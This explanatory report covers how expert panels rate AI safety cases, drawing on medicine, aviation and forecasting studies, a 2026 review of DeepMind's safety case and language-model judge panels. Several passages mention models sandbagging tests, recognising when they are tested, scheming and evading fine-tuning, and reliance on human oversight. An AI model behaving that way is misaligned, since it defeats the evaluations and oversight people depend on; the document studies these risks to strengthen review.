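Review organisers usually look for specialists because they expect specialists to rate more reliably than other people. But "specialist" covers three kinds of expertise. Subject experts know the AI system and its hazards, so they can judge whether a model that fails a hacking test might still break into a real company. Experts in safety-case method know how to check an argument, and notice when a developer counts nine versions of one test as nine separate results. Experienced raters have practice with the rating scale, whether or not they know about AI or safety cases.

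Few people have expertise in all three areas: the hazard being assessed, safety cases, and language models. A biologist who has worked on dangerous viruses for twenty years may never have read a safety case, and a railway assessor who has reviewed fifty may know nothing about language models. Most of the evidence about how expertise affects ratings comes from medicine and aviation. The main exception is a 2026 study of chatbot answers, which concerns AI safety testing but not safety cases.

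### Experts in the subject

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and eating disorders. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the answers, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each answer. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice answers and discussing where they disagreed. Each then rated every answer on eight five-point scales with a written description of each grade.

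The single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.269 overall, almost the same as the figure for overall quality in the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues. The correlation was lowest on the scales closest to safety, at 0.186 for the severity of potential harm, 0.161 for its likelihood and 0.087 for whether the answer made the chatbot's limits clear. It was highest for active listening, at only 0.295.

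Disagreement also varied with the topic. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations differed from the psychiatrists' average by about 0.60 grades, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. The gap in disagreement between suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit disorder is probably not due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a grade.

Psychiatrists A and C disagreed consistently on the scale for the chatbot's limits. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A used 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. In later interviews, C reported giving high grades only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

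Krippendorff's alpha for this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the answers in opposite orders. For example, if one reviewer gave every answer a 2 and another gave every answer a 4, alpha would be close to −1. Most of C's ratings on this scale reflect only that the answer lacked the reminder.

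Jafari and colleagues trace the pattern to three clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B asked whether the answer would lead a person to seek help, and C gave the most weight to the user's culture and circumstances. This explanation fits the ratings, but the study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate the philosophy from the habits of the person who holds it. A second psychiatrist who put safety first might have disagreed with A just as much. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people can easily find a principle to explain what they have already done.

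The researchers doubt that more training would have helped. They argue that long discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that agreement would require someone to give up a defensible clinical view. But they could have split the disputed scale into two yes-or-no questions about whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot must include the reminder, but the organisers could settle that policy question before rating starts.

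The harm ratings are hard to interpret because the paper first describes 5 as the best grade on every scale, and later says that higher grades on the harm scales mean more harm. C's average of 4.73 for severity could therefore mean that C found the answers almost harmless or very dangerous. Either way, C's grades clustered at one end of the scale, which tends to lower the correlation even when reviewers largely agree.

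The study shows that certification and a short briefing don't guarantee agreement among psychiatrists. It had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether psychiatrists agree more than other people would. Jafari and colleagues also cite work by Gordon and colleagues, which suggests that experts often fail to settle disagreements among crowd workers and add professional disagreements of their own. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that clinicians' judgement of suicide risk was only marginally more accurate than chance.

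### Flight instructors and airline pilots

In *Improving Scoring Consistency of Flight Performance through Inter-Rater Reliability Analyses*, Smith, Niemczyk and McCurry studied four instructor pilots at one flight school. They watched videos of ten student flights in a computer-based trainer and gave each flight a single score from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). The instructors sat in the same room but couldn't talk to each other. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.38 across the six pairs of instructors and ranged from 0 to 0.50. Smith and colleagues wanted at least 0.70 and concluded that reliability was low.

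| Pair of instructors | Flights with the same score | Flights one grade apart | Flights two or three grades apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The instructors seem to agree much more closely than the kappa suggests, because plain kappa treats a one-grade difference the same as a larger one. Instructors 1 and 3 had a kappa of zero, yet they gave the same score to two flights and differed by one grade on six others. Across all six pairs, half of the comparisons match exactly and 90% are within one grade. The single-rater intraclass correlation for the same scores is 0.79, far above the psychiatrists' 0.269.

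This doesn't mean flying is easier to judge than therapy. The ten flights ranged from very poor to excellent, and items that differ that much are easier to rate consistently. The instructors also worked at the same school and used its usual scoring guide. However, even a one-grade difference can matter to a flight school, because it can decide whether a student passes.

Smith and colleagues partly blame the scoring guide, which defined "excellent" only as far above the required standard. For altitude, the standard was to stay within 200 feet of the starting height. They suggest limits of 50 feet for a 5, 100 for a 4, 150 for a 3 and 200 for a 2. This should help even experienced instructors, because they can't know from flying how the school distinguishes a 3 from a 4. The researchers collected no information about the instructors' experience, so they couldn't test whether the more experienced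 ones agreed more.

Rank is a closer measure of expertise. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots scored other pilots on six five-point criteria, and the ratings varied considerably between flight examiners, captains and first officers. In a second study, 18 pilots of these ranks explained their thinking aloud in pairs, and the researchers concluded that there were good reasons for the differences. People with different jobs may notice different things in the same flight, so a panel of mixed ranks may learn more from its disagreements than a panel of examiners alone.

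Subject knowledge can make ratings more valid even when it doesn't increase agreement. Reviewers who have never heard of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, may all give DeepMind's test results the same high grade. Specialists might disagree about how likely the model was to sandbag, but they would at least consider the possibility in their ratings. Organisers who chose the group with the higher agreement would then get the less valid ratings.

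### Experts in judging evidence

Safety-case methods are harder to study because experienced assessors don't all work the same way. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) report from their earlier interviews that assessment varies substantially between safety experts and that important assessments often rest on subjective judgement.

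Medicine is a close parallel because its reviewers also grade evidence that other people produced. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating the quality of evidence for a medical conclusion. They start with a body of studies and consider reasons to trust it less, such as imprecise results or studies that address the question only indirectly.

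Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the group behind GRADE rated the evidence for the same 16 medical outcomes. Everyone completed two training exercises, then recorded an overall impression before applying GRADE's criteria. The reliability of individual ratings for these first impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the specialists. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the specialists had no visible advantage. Both groups reached moderate agreement when they applied the criteria.

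This is direct evidence against the claim that experts in research methods agree more than novices, at least when they judge by overall impression. But the students were studying research methods, so they knew more about the subject than most members of the public. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarises several studies of GRADE and reports that agreement on the overall grade ranges from fair to substantial, depending partly on the raters' experience. Experience may therefore matter more when raters have to apply detailed criteria or when the novices know less than these students did.

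Agreement also depends heavily on the evidence being rated. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* describes an early trial of GRADE in which 17 people received the same instructions and graded 12 sets of evidence. Their kappa ranged from 0 for some outcomes to 0.82 for others. Reviewers' reliability on one kind of claim is therefore a poor guide to their reliability on another. Organisers should measure agreement separately for, say, claims about test scores and claims about how a model will behave in deployment.

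### What training on the instrument can change

Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) tested training more directly in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool*. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical research. Users of its tool judge whether a clinical trial has a low, unclear or high risk of several kinds of bias, such as bias from patients knowing which treatment they were getting.

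The researchers recruited four doctoral students of physical therapy with no experience of the tool. They randomly assigned two to a one-hour lecture with optional reading. The other two received about eight hours of training: the same lecture, detailed written instructions, ten practice articles to rate, and a discussion of their answers with an experienced rater. Each student then rated 56 trials of treatments for knee pain. Two experienced raters assessed the same trials to provide a reference.

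| Agreement (weighted kappa) | Lecture only | About eight hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students, rating separately | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Between the students' joint answer and the experienced raters' | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The students who received the full training agreed with each other almost perfectly. They also matched the experienced raters better than the group without it did on every kind of bias, but the difference was statistically significant for only two kinds. The largest difference was for missing patient data, where kappa was 0.10 without the full training and about 0.62 with it. These results compare the two groups after training, since nobody measured the students beforehand.

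When the trained students judged whether the people measuring the results knew which treatment each patient had received, they agreed perfectly with each other, but their kappa with the experienced raters was only 0.41. The students had apparently learned to apply the rule consistently, but often not as the experienced raters did. Measuring only the agreement between students would not have revealed this difference.

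The comparison favours the trained pair in two ways. The trained students used the same written instructions as the experienced raters, and one of those raters had trained them, so part of the improvement means only that they had learned that team's rules. Each group also had only one pair, so the trained students may have been better matched. The study also can't separate the effect of the practice from that of the instructions, which the researchers had adapted to trials of physical therapy for knee arthritis. If most of the improvement came from the instructions, organisers could get much of the benefit by writing clearer ones.

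Training can also make ratings more consistent within a team without making them agree more with other teams' ratings. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, outside reviewers trained on ten practice trials and met regularly to compare their judgements. Their ratings of physical therapy trials still agreed poorly with those that Cochrane's own reviewers had published. Similarly, staff at one consultancy may all agree on their ratings of a safety case but differ greatly from staff at another.

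Xie, in *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, measured agreement before and after training. In the study, 29 flight instructors at Purdue University graded student pilots in scripted videos. Some then attended a workshop on observing behaviour, understanding each grading category and applying a common standard, while the others served as a control group. The workshop group reached significantly higher agreement with each other and with the reference grades. Similar training for flight-school examiners has had mixed results elsewhere.

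Xie's participants were already qualified instructors, so the workshop taught them something that their experience of flying and teaching had not. The psychiatrists might also have benefited from longer training with more specific instructions, but Jafari and colleagues didn't really test this. The psychiatrists' 90 minutes of preparation were closer to da Costa and colleagues' one-hour lecture than to the full eight hours.

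### When the overall opinion comes first

Reviewers using the illustrative decision tree for safety cases answer four questions, and their answers determine the rating. Nair and colleagues found that experienced assessors often first form an overall opinion of whether the evidence is complete and appropriate, and give specific reasons only when someone questions them. These reasons concern how the evidence was produced, which techniques and people were involved, and the characteristics of the evidence itself.

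Reviewers who choose a rating before they can explain it aren't necessarily inventing their reasons. An assessor who has read a hundred hazard logs may see at once that something is missing and need a few minutes to work out what. But reviewers who already have a rating in mind may also answer the questions in whatever way produces it. Someone who distrusts DeepMind's case, for example, might answer "no" when asked whether the argument follows, even though their real objection is to the tests. The form would look like careful reasoning but would mislead a developer who used it to decide what to fix.

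The psychiatrists' ratings also suggest that an evaluator's overall opinion can influence ratings on several scales. A harm can be severe but unlikely, so ratings of severity and likelihood should often differ. But the two had a correlation of 0.914, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on a general sense of risk. Alternatively, the dangerous answers in this set may have been more likely to cause harm and the harm may also have been more severe. Either way, the second scale added little information.

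People who give the same reasons may still give different ratings. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, three pairs of airline captains assessed a captain and a first officer in two videos. Some reached different assessments for the same or similar reasons. If organisers want the reasons to determine the rating, they have to specify how, as Certus users do when they write a rule for combining grades.

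One solution is to record each reviewer's overall rating first, then ask the detailed questions, and then let the reviewer revise the rating. The GRADE participants did the first two steps. The revisions would show organisers whether the questions change anyone's mind. If 40 reviewers answer four questions each and none changes their rating, they are probably only using the questions to document a decision they have already made. If many ratings change, the reviewers can explain what they had missed. People may defend an opinion once they have written it down, so organisers could ask half of the reviewers to start with the questions and compare the results.

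Novices need the questions more because they have no earlier cases on which to base an overall opinion. Experienced reviewers may resist a fixed order, as experienced test pilots did, but the questions can help them too. Nair and colleagues compared their interviews with safety experts against 16 checklists from aerospace, avionics, rail and defence, and found three factors in the checklists that hadn't come up in the interviews.

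Nair and colleagues built a tool that derives confidence in a piece of evidence from ratings of specific factors. These cover the evidence's trustworthiness, such as whether competent and independent people produced it, and its appropriateness for the claim. Assessors can spread their belief over several grades, for example 50% "excellent" and 50% "good" for a team's competence. An assessor who knows nothing about the team can leave the belief unassigned instead of having to choose a middle grade. The tool then combines the ratings, weighting each factor. This makes the reasons for the result visible, but whether it improves the judgement depends on whether assessors consider each factor separately or let their overall opinion decide every answer.

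### Choosing evaluators and deciding how many to use

In NASA's guidance on test pilots, Bailey and colleagues repeat Harper and Cooper's rule that evaluation pilots should represent the people who will fly the aircraft and have experience of the operation in question. Under United States military guidance, every evaluator must also be a test pilot who has trained on the Cooper-Harper scale and has experience with the class of aircraft being evaluated.

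A safety case has no obvious equivalent of the pilot who will fly the aircraft. For a claim about monitoring, the equivalent might be the engineer who answers alerts at night. For a claim about shutting the system down, it might be an executive. Flight-test engineers sometimes ask an expert pilot to judge an aircraft on behalf of the least skilled pilots who will fly it. Reviewers could likewise judge whether a tired engineer would follow the emergency procedure, but they would be extrapolating, and someone who has worked night shifts may be a better judge of this than a safety researcher.

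The military guidance recommends three to six pilots for each test condition. Bailey and colleagues say that statistical significance would usually take more pilots than a programme can afford, and that engineers who want it should look for large differences. They cite a 1963 experiment by Kidd and Bull, in which the ratings of a few pilots who spent longer on their evaluations had the same central tendency as those of a larger group with less time. The larger group's comments were less consistent and less useful.

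It takes time to find a flaw in a long argument, which is a good reason to give three safety-case reviewers two months instead of giving twelve reviewers two weeks. But this only works if the few reviewers have similar standards. If Jafari and colleagues had replaced psychiatrist C with someone who thought like A, the average rating for the chatbot's limits would have been much higher. The number of reviewers needed also depends on the scale. With the psychiatrists' single-rater reliability of 0.269, the average of six reviewers would have a reliability of only about 0.69, while with the instructor pilots' 0.79, three reviewers are enough to reach about 0.92. Organisers therefore need a small trial of the scale before they can decide how many reviewers to hire.

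Bailey and colleagues recommend a similar trial for flight tests. A pilot with relevant expertise tries out the briefings, tasks and performance limits, and the engineers correct whatever is unclear. That pilot then takes no part in the formal evaluation. For a safety case, one experienced reviewer could test the definitions and questions on an older case, so that the organisers find out early if a term such as "internal deployment" is unclear. This reviewer would be excluded from the final ratings because their opinions have already shaped the questions.

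Pilots from the manufacturer and the military test the F-35 fighter together and both give ratings and comments, but the military decides whether the aircraft meets the requirement. When one rating is far from the rest, the comments should show whether the cause is the aircraft, the demands of the task or something peculiar to that flight. A safety-case review could include the developer's staff in the same way. They know the system best but have the most to gain from a good rating, so the organisers should report their ratings separately and leave the decision to someone else.

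### What untrained reviewers can and cannot do

Da Costa and colleagues' results suggest that untrained reviewers can help with questions whose answers are usually stated in a document. The two students who had attended only the lecture reached a kappa of 0.81 with the experienced raters on whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. That figure is for the joint answer they gave after discussing their differences. When they rated separately, their agreement with each other was never above 0.38 on any kind of bias. Untrained reviewers should therefore do such checks in pairs, although this advice rests on a single pair of doctoral students.

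The same two students had a kappa of only 0.10 on missing patient data, even after discussion. That question requires a reviewer to judge whether the gaps could have changed the result, and many experienced Cochrane reviewers also find it the most difficult. The students who had instructions and practice did much better, so some difficult judgements become manageable once an expert has written a rule. Experts can write a rule for missing data because thousands of trials have had the same problem, but they may not be able to write one for a new kind of AI model whose failures nobody has seen yet.

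The following division of work applies these findings to safety cases. It is an inference from medicine and aviation, and nobody has tested it.

| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Check that figures in the case match the documents it cites | Two untrained reviewers |
| Find key terms that the developer never defined | Two untrained reviewers with a list of what to look for |
| Grade a familiar type of evidence using detailed rules | Newly trained reviewers, with an expert checking a sample |
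| Judge whether the conclusion follows from the claims | An expert in safety-case method |
| Judge whether test results carry over to deployment | A subject expert |
| Look for threats that the developer has missed | Subject experts from several fields |

Untrained reviewers shouldn't give an overall confidence rating, because it depends on all of these tasks. Nor should an expert in only one field give that rating alone. A safety engineer might approve the logic of DeepMind's case without realising that a model can recognise when it is being tested, and an AI researcher might approve the tests without noticing that "a few research teams" had become "the whole company". Each could rate the part they understand and choose "can't judge" for the rest.

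None of the studies described here had novices and specialists rate the same safety case, so they can't show how much each kind of expertise helps. To test this, organisers could recruit AI researchers, safety engineers and people with neither background, and give a random half of each group a day's training on the rating scale. Everyone would then rate the same set of arguments, some sound and some with planted flaws. Half of the flaws would be technical, such as a test that the model could easily recognise as a test, and half logical, such as a conclusion broader than its evidence. If the AI researchers found no more of the technical flaws than people with neither background, organisers would have little reason to pay for their expertise on this kind of task. If trained reviewers agreed with each other more than untrained ones but found no more flaws, the training would have made the ratings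 more consistent but not more accurate.

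## Collecting judgements from a panel

If panel members talk before rating, some may anchor on the first number they hear or defer to the most senior member. But if they never talk, a reviewer may misread a claim without anyone noticing. Structured methods therefore usually start with private ratings and let reviewers compare them later. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from forecasting and ecology, not from AI safety cases.

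### Why reviewers should rate alone first

A panel is more reliable than one reviewer only if its members make different mistakes. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *c*, the average of *n* reviewers has as much random error as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. If early discussion raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, a panel of six becomes equivalent to fewer than two independent reviewers.

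Private notes also preserve doubts that a group might forget. In the 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues each read the case and wrote down their concerns before discussing it. At the end, they returned to these notes and found four significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it partially. Another was that the case is meant to show that the model lacks this ability, but it also relies on human oversight, which belongs in an argument that the company could control a capable model.

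### Delphi

In a Delphi study, reviewers answer in several rounds and never learn who gave which answer.

1. Each reviewer receives the same claim and evidence, and privately sends the organisers a rating with reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, without names.
3. Each reviewer privately keeps or changes their rating. Those who remain far from the others explain why.
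4. The organisers repeat the second and third steps until they reach a limit they set beforehand, then combine the final ratings.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior reviewer to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to back down. But misunderstandings can last for several rounds because nobody can ask a quick question. If one reviewer thinks "internal deployment" means a few research teams and another thinks it means all of Google, a summary of their numbers won't reveal this.

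Organisers who keep running rounds until the ratings are close together put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds, or when the ratings stop changing, is safer, even if the ratings are still far apart.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe these steps:

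1. **Investigate.** Each expert works out what the questions mean and privately gives a best guess with a lower and an upper limit.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see how their answers compare. A facilitator helps them agree on what the questions mean, share evidence and challenge each other's reasoning.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the final answers with a mathematical rule.

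The discussion is not meant to produce consensus. An expert who is still unconvinced afterwards should give a final answer that shows it.

For a probability, the organisers ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. For a quantity, they also ask how sure the expert is that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, a reviewer estimating how many ways around a model's safeguards an outside red team will find in ten days might say at least 2, at most 12 and most likely 5, and be 80% sure of the range. Hemming and colleagues usually restrict this confidence level to between 50% and 100%, because an expert who is less than 50% sure thinks the true value probably lies outside their own limits.

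Hemming and colleagues also advise organisers to hold back background data until the discussion, since experts may anchor on it even when it is irrelevant. Reviewers have to read a safety case before they rate it, but organisers can still hold back earlier reviews and the developer's own confidence estimate.

An IDEA panel can answer about 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, a safety case with 500 nodes would take at least 25 days, so organisers have to select the claims that matter most to the decision. Experts can also take part remotely by email, which is cheap and can include everyone, but they may engage less and leave disagreements unresolved. Workshops cost more, but participants are more likely to accept the results.

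### Whether discussion makes a panel more accurate

Hemming and colleagues report that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process, as the IDEA protocol does, made experts' answers more accurate. The main test was a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. This is better evidence than a rise in agreement, because the organisers could compare the forecasts with what happened. But IDEA's developers ran the tests, and the experts were forecasting world events rather than judging arguments.

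When choosing panel members, a record of scored answers may be a good guide to accuracy even if reputation and seniority are poor ones. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In conservation, researchers could not tell in advance which experts would be reliable, but in the tournament, past performance on similar questions did identify the most valuable experts.

To find out whether discussion helped their own panel, organisers need to include seed questions and look at the panel's combined answer. In this invented example, five reviewers predict the score a second team will get when it repeats a test. The correct answer is 40.

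| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 30, 45, 50, 60, 65 | 48, 50, 50, 51, 51 |
| Panel's mean | 50 | 50 |
| Squared error of the mean | 100 | 100 |
| Variance between reviewers | 150 | 1.2 |
| Average squared error of one reviewer | 250 | 101.2 |

The last row is always the sum of the two rows above it. Reviewers who move towards the panel's mean therefore become more accurate on average, even if nobody has learned anything about the test. The panel's answer is no better than before, and it is more misleading because the true score was within the range of the first estimates but is outside the range of the second.

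### Mean, median and weighted average

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to combine several judgements into one. The group can agree on an answer, or an analyst can apply a mathematical rule. The choice of rule can matter a great deal.

Suppose five reviewers rate the claim that a company will take its AI system offline within one day of learning that the safety case no longer holds. Their ratings are 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 20%. The reviewer who gave 20% did best on the seed questions and gets 40% of the weight under performance weighting. The other four get 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%, in the order listed.

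| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 70% |
| Median | 80% |
| Performance-weighted mean | 56.5% |

If the company requires 75% confidence, the claim passes only under the median. The median would still be 80% if the lowest rating were 0% or 79%, so a lone dissenter's exact rating has no effect on it, whether that reviewer is careless or perceptive. The mean gives the dissenter some influence, and performance weighting gives the most here. But if the dissenter had failed the seed questions and the other four had equal weights, the weighted result would be 82.5%. Organisers should choose the rule before they see any ratings, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. For verbal grades, which form an ordinal scale, the median is the safest choice.

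None of these figures shows that the panel is split. Five reviewers who all said 70% would produce the same mean as this panel, where four gave higher ratings and one gave 20%. The figures also leave out the reviewers' reasons. The first four may have relied on a successful shutdown drill, while the fifth noticed that managers had announced the drill in advance. If the other four missed this, they may all need to lower their ratings.

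A panel can even contradict itself if it votes on each claim separately. DeepMind's conclusion depends on both the necessity claim and the inability claim. Three reviewers might vote as follows:

| Reviewer | Accepts the necessity claim | Accepts the inability claim | Accepts the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

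A majority of reviewers can accept each claim in a safety case while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from those claims. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Organisers have to decide in advance whether the panel's verdict comes from its votes on the claims or its votes on the conclusion. They should also publish both sets of votes, since a mismatch shows that the reviewers who reject the conclusion do so for different reasons.

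### How the 2026 review was organised

Barrett and colleagues had six reviewers, who each worked about one day a week for three months. Some had never worked on a safety case, so the team began by studying safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 method. Each reviewer then independently read DeepMind's paper and listed what DeepMind might have wanted the case to achieve. Together they came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

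The team then worked as a group to model the system, brainstorm ways it could cause severe harm and develop four of them in detail. Two members each checked the logic of one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Others searched for counter-examples and weighed the evidence.

Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against a safety case. In one, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. In another, they disputed the comparison between AI systems and human employees, because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, many copies can fail in the same way, and people may be unable to check everything the systems produce. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are never enough by themselves. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about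 how an organisation develops and manages its products.

Counter-cases are meant to offset the bias of people who want to show that their system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues (2025) compare developers and reviewers to defence and prosecution lawyers, whose opposing biases largely cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, in which reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

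A reviewer who has spent weeks arguing against a system may find it hard to rate the case fairly, so organisers could ask people who wrote neither the case nor the counter-cases to give the final ratings. They should also keep in mind that the three counter-cases in this review mostly show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, which is different from showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

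### What the team recommends

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the most experienced member lead the team and choose the other members for expertise that fits the case. A new team should hold a workshop with an outside specialist and practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, so that it can compare results. Everyone should then read the new case alone. The leader sorts their concerns and assigns further work according to each person's skills.

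They also want reviewers to redo some of the developer's analysis, such as working out how the system could cause harm. This takes time, but it helps reviewers understand the system and stops them from considering only the dangers the developer listed. If a developer has to keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

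Taken together, the notes from members' first individual readings already contained many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail, and it was clear that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more of the problems. A few experienced people reading separately might therefore be enough to send a weak case back to its developer. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a full review could be faster than theirs, which covered only one round of criticism.

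### A panel of 50 language models

Language models can follow the same procedure much faster. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel from 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, with ten roles used twice. They also set the model's randomness high to encourage varied answers.

In each round, every instance gave the probability of an event. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, the instances received a summary and all the individual answers, then gave new probabilities, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

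These weights are higher for instances that change their answers less, whether or not the answers are accurate. An instance that gave the same wrong answer in every round would have a standard deviation of zero and, if the formula were applied literally, infinite weight. If the panel agreed in the first round, there would be no changes from which to calculate weights.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that appeared after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, who in some cases had over six months of extra information. Its probabilities were also less extreme, which can improve calibration without improving resolution. The result therefore doesn't show that the panel was better at telling which events would happen.

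The panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, but the evidence for this falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the pattern is real, a wide spread of ratings is a useful warning that the panel may be wrong.

The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in a cyber misuse safety case was to hold. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 points, so a single run could not reliably rank most of the first seven.

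### Reproducible answers and shared errors

Barrett and colleagues argue that a panel of model copies is more reproducible than a panel of human experts and can be more transparent. Anyone can rerun their published script and inspect the answers. But the copies learned from the same data, so they will often make the same mistakes. With an error correlation of 0.5, 50 copies count as about two independent forecasters, and so do a thousand. Telling a model to answer as an economist doesn't add to its knowledge of economics. Repeating the procedure ten times measures the randomness in the answers but can't detect an error that occurs every time.

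The model's age also limits the results. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Its estimate for scheming is based on training data from before DeepMind published its tests of scheming ability. A newer model may forecast better, but copies of it would still share errors.

Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts. Organisers who do this should show the experts the models' answers only after the first private ratings, since the answers could also anchor those ratings. They could also use models from several companies, although these may have been trained on much of the same text.

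### AgentStripes

More recent results show that an automated panel's ratings can be consistent and still depend heavily on the material it is given. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, for how well developers have built a released AI agent to be safe, reliable and easy to monitor. Three language-model judges rate up to 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level. An agent that lacks certain essential safeguards can't reach a high level, however high its other ratings are.

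Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public code repositories, using Anthropic's Claude models as judges. They then compared the results with those of other panels.

| | Same evidence | Different panel, and usually different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with the same level | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
| Cohen's kappa for levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for individual ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |

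When the evidence changed, the judges still gave similar ratings to the capabilities they rated, but the levels agreed no better than chance. The two results differ because alpha leaves out capabilities that one of the panels could not assess. The judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, although the median repository had over 130 relevant ones. If the file that limits how long an agent can run was not among those they saw, they might be unable to assess that safeguard, and the level could change.

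Two panels of models reading extracts from a long safety case might agree on every claim they both rate and still reach different verdicts because one never saw a crucial test. Organisers should therefore record what each judge read and treat "not seen" differently from "not supported". In an automatic check, 99% of the judges' quotations appeared in the files, but nobody has tested whether the quotations support the ratings.

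AgentStripes rates software releases, not safety cases. Its developers ran the study themselves, revised their rules after seeing results and used no human raters. The figures therefore show how consistent the judges were, but not whether experts would agree with them.

### Models that look for objections

Other researchers use language models to help with parts of a safety-case review. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites earlier tools such as CoDefeater, which uses language models to find defeaters, and ATTEST, which automates the review and updating of arguments. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes an automatic assessment of the defeaters a model produces, which two safety experts had checked by hand in earlier work. The aim is to make the check less subjective, and the paper tries the method on cases about adaptive cruise control and the Large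 Hadron Collider.

Automation can apply one standard consistently, but people still have to choose the standard, and human experts have to confirm that it picks out the serious objections. Using a model to find defeaters is probably safer than using it to rate confidence, because a bad objection wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a bad rating may influence the decision directly. Reviewers should still list their own defeaters first, so that the model's suggestions add to their ideas instead of replacing them.

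### Reporting a split panel

Whoever decides on deployment needs to know how far apart the reviewers are, why they disagree and what could settle the matter. For the five reviewers who rated the shutdown claim, the report could say:

> Four of the five reviewers were 75% to 90% confident in this claim, mainly because staff completed a shutdown drill in six hours. The fifth was 20% confident, because managers had announced the drill in advance and no customers lost service. Discussion did not change the ratings. An unannounced drill that interrupts service would be a better test.

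This is more useful than "70% confidence" because the decision-maker can act on it, for example by ordering another drill, delaying deployment or giving an outside body the power to shut the system down. If they go ahead anyway, the record shows which objection they overruled.

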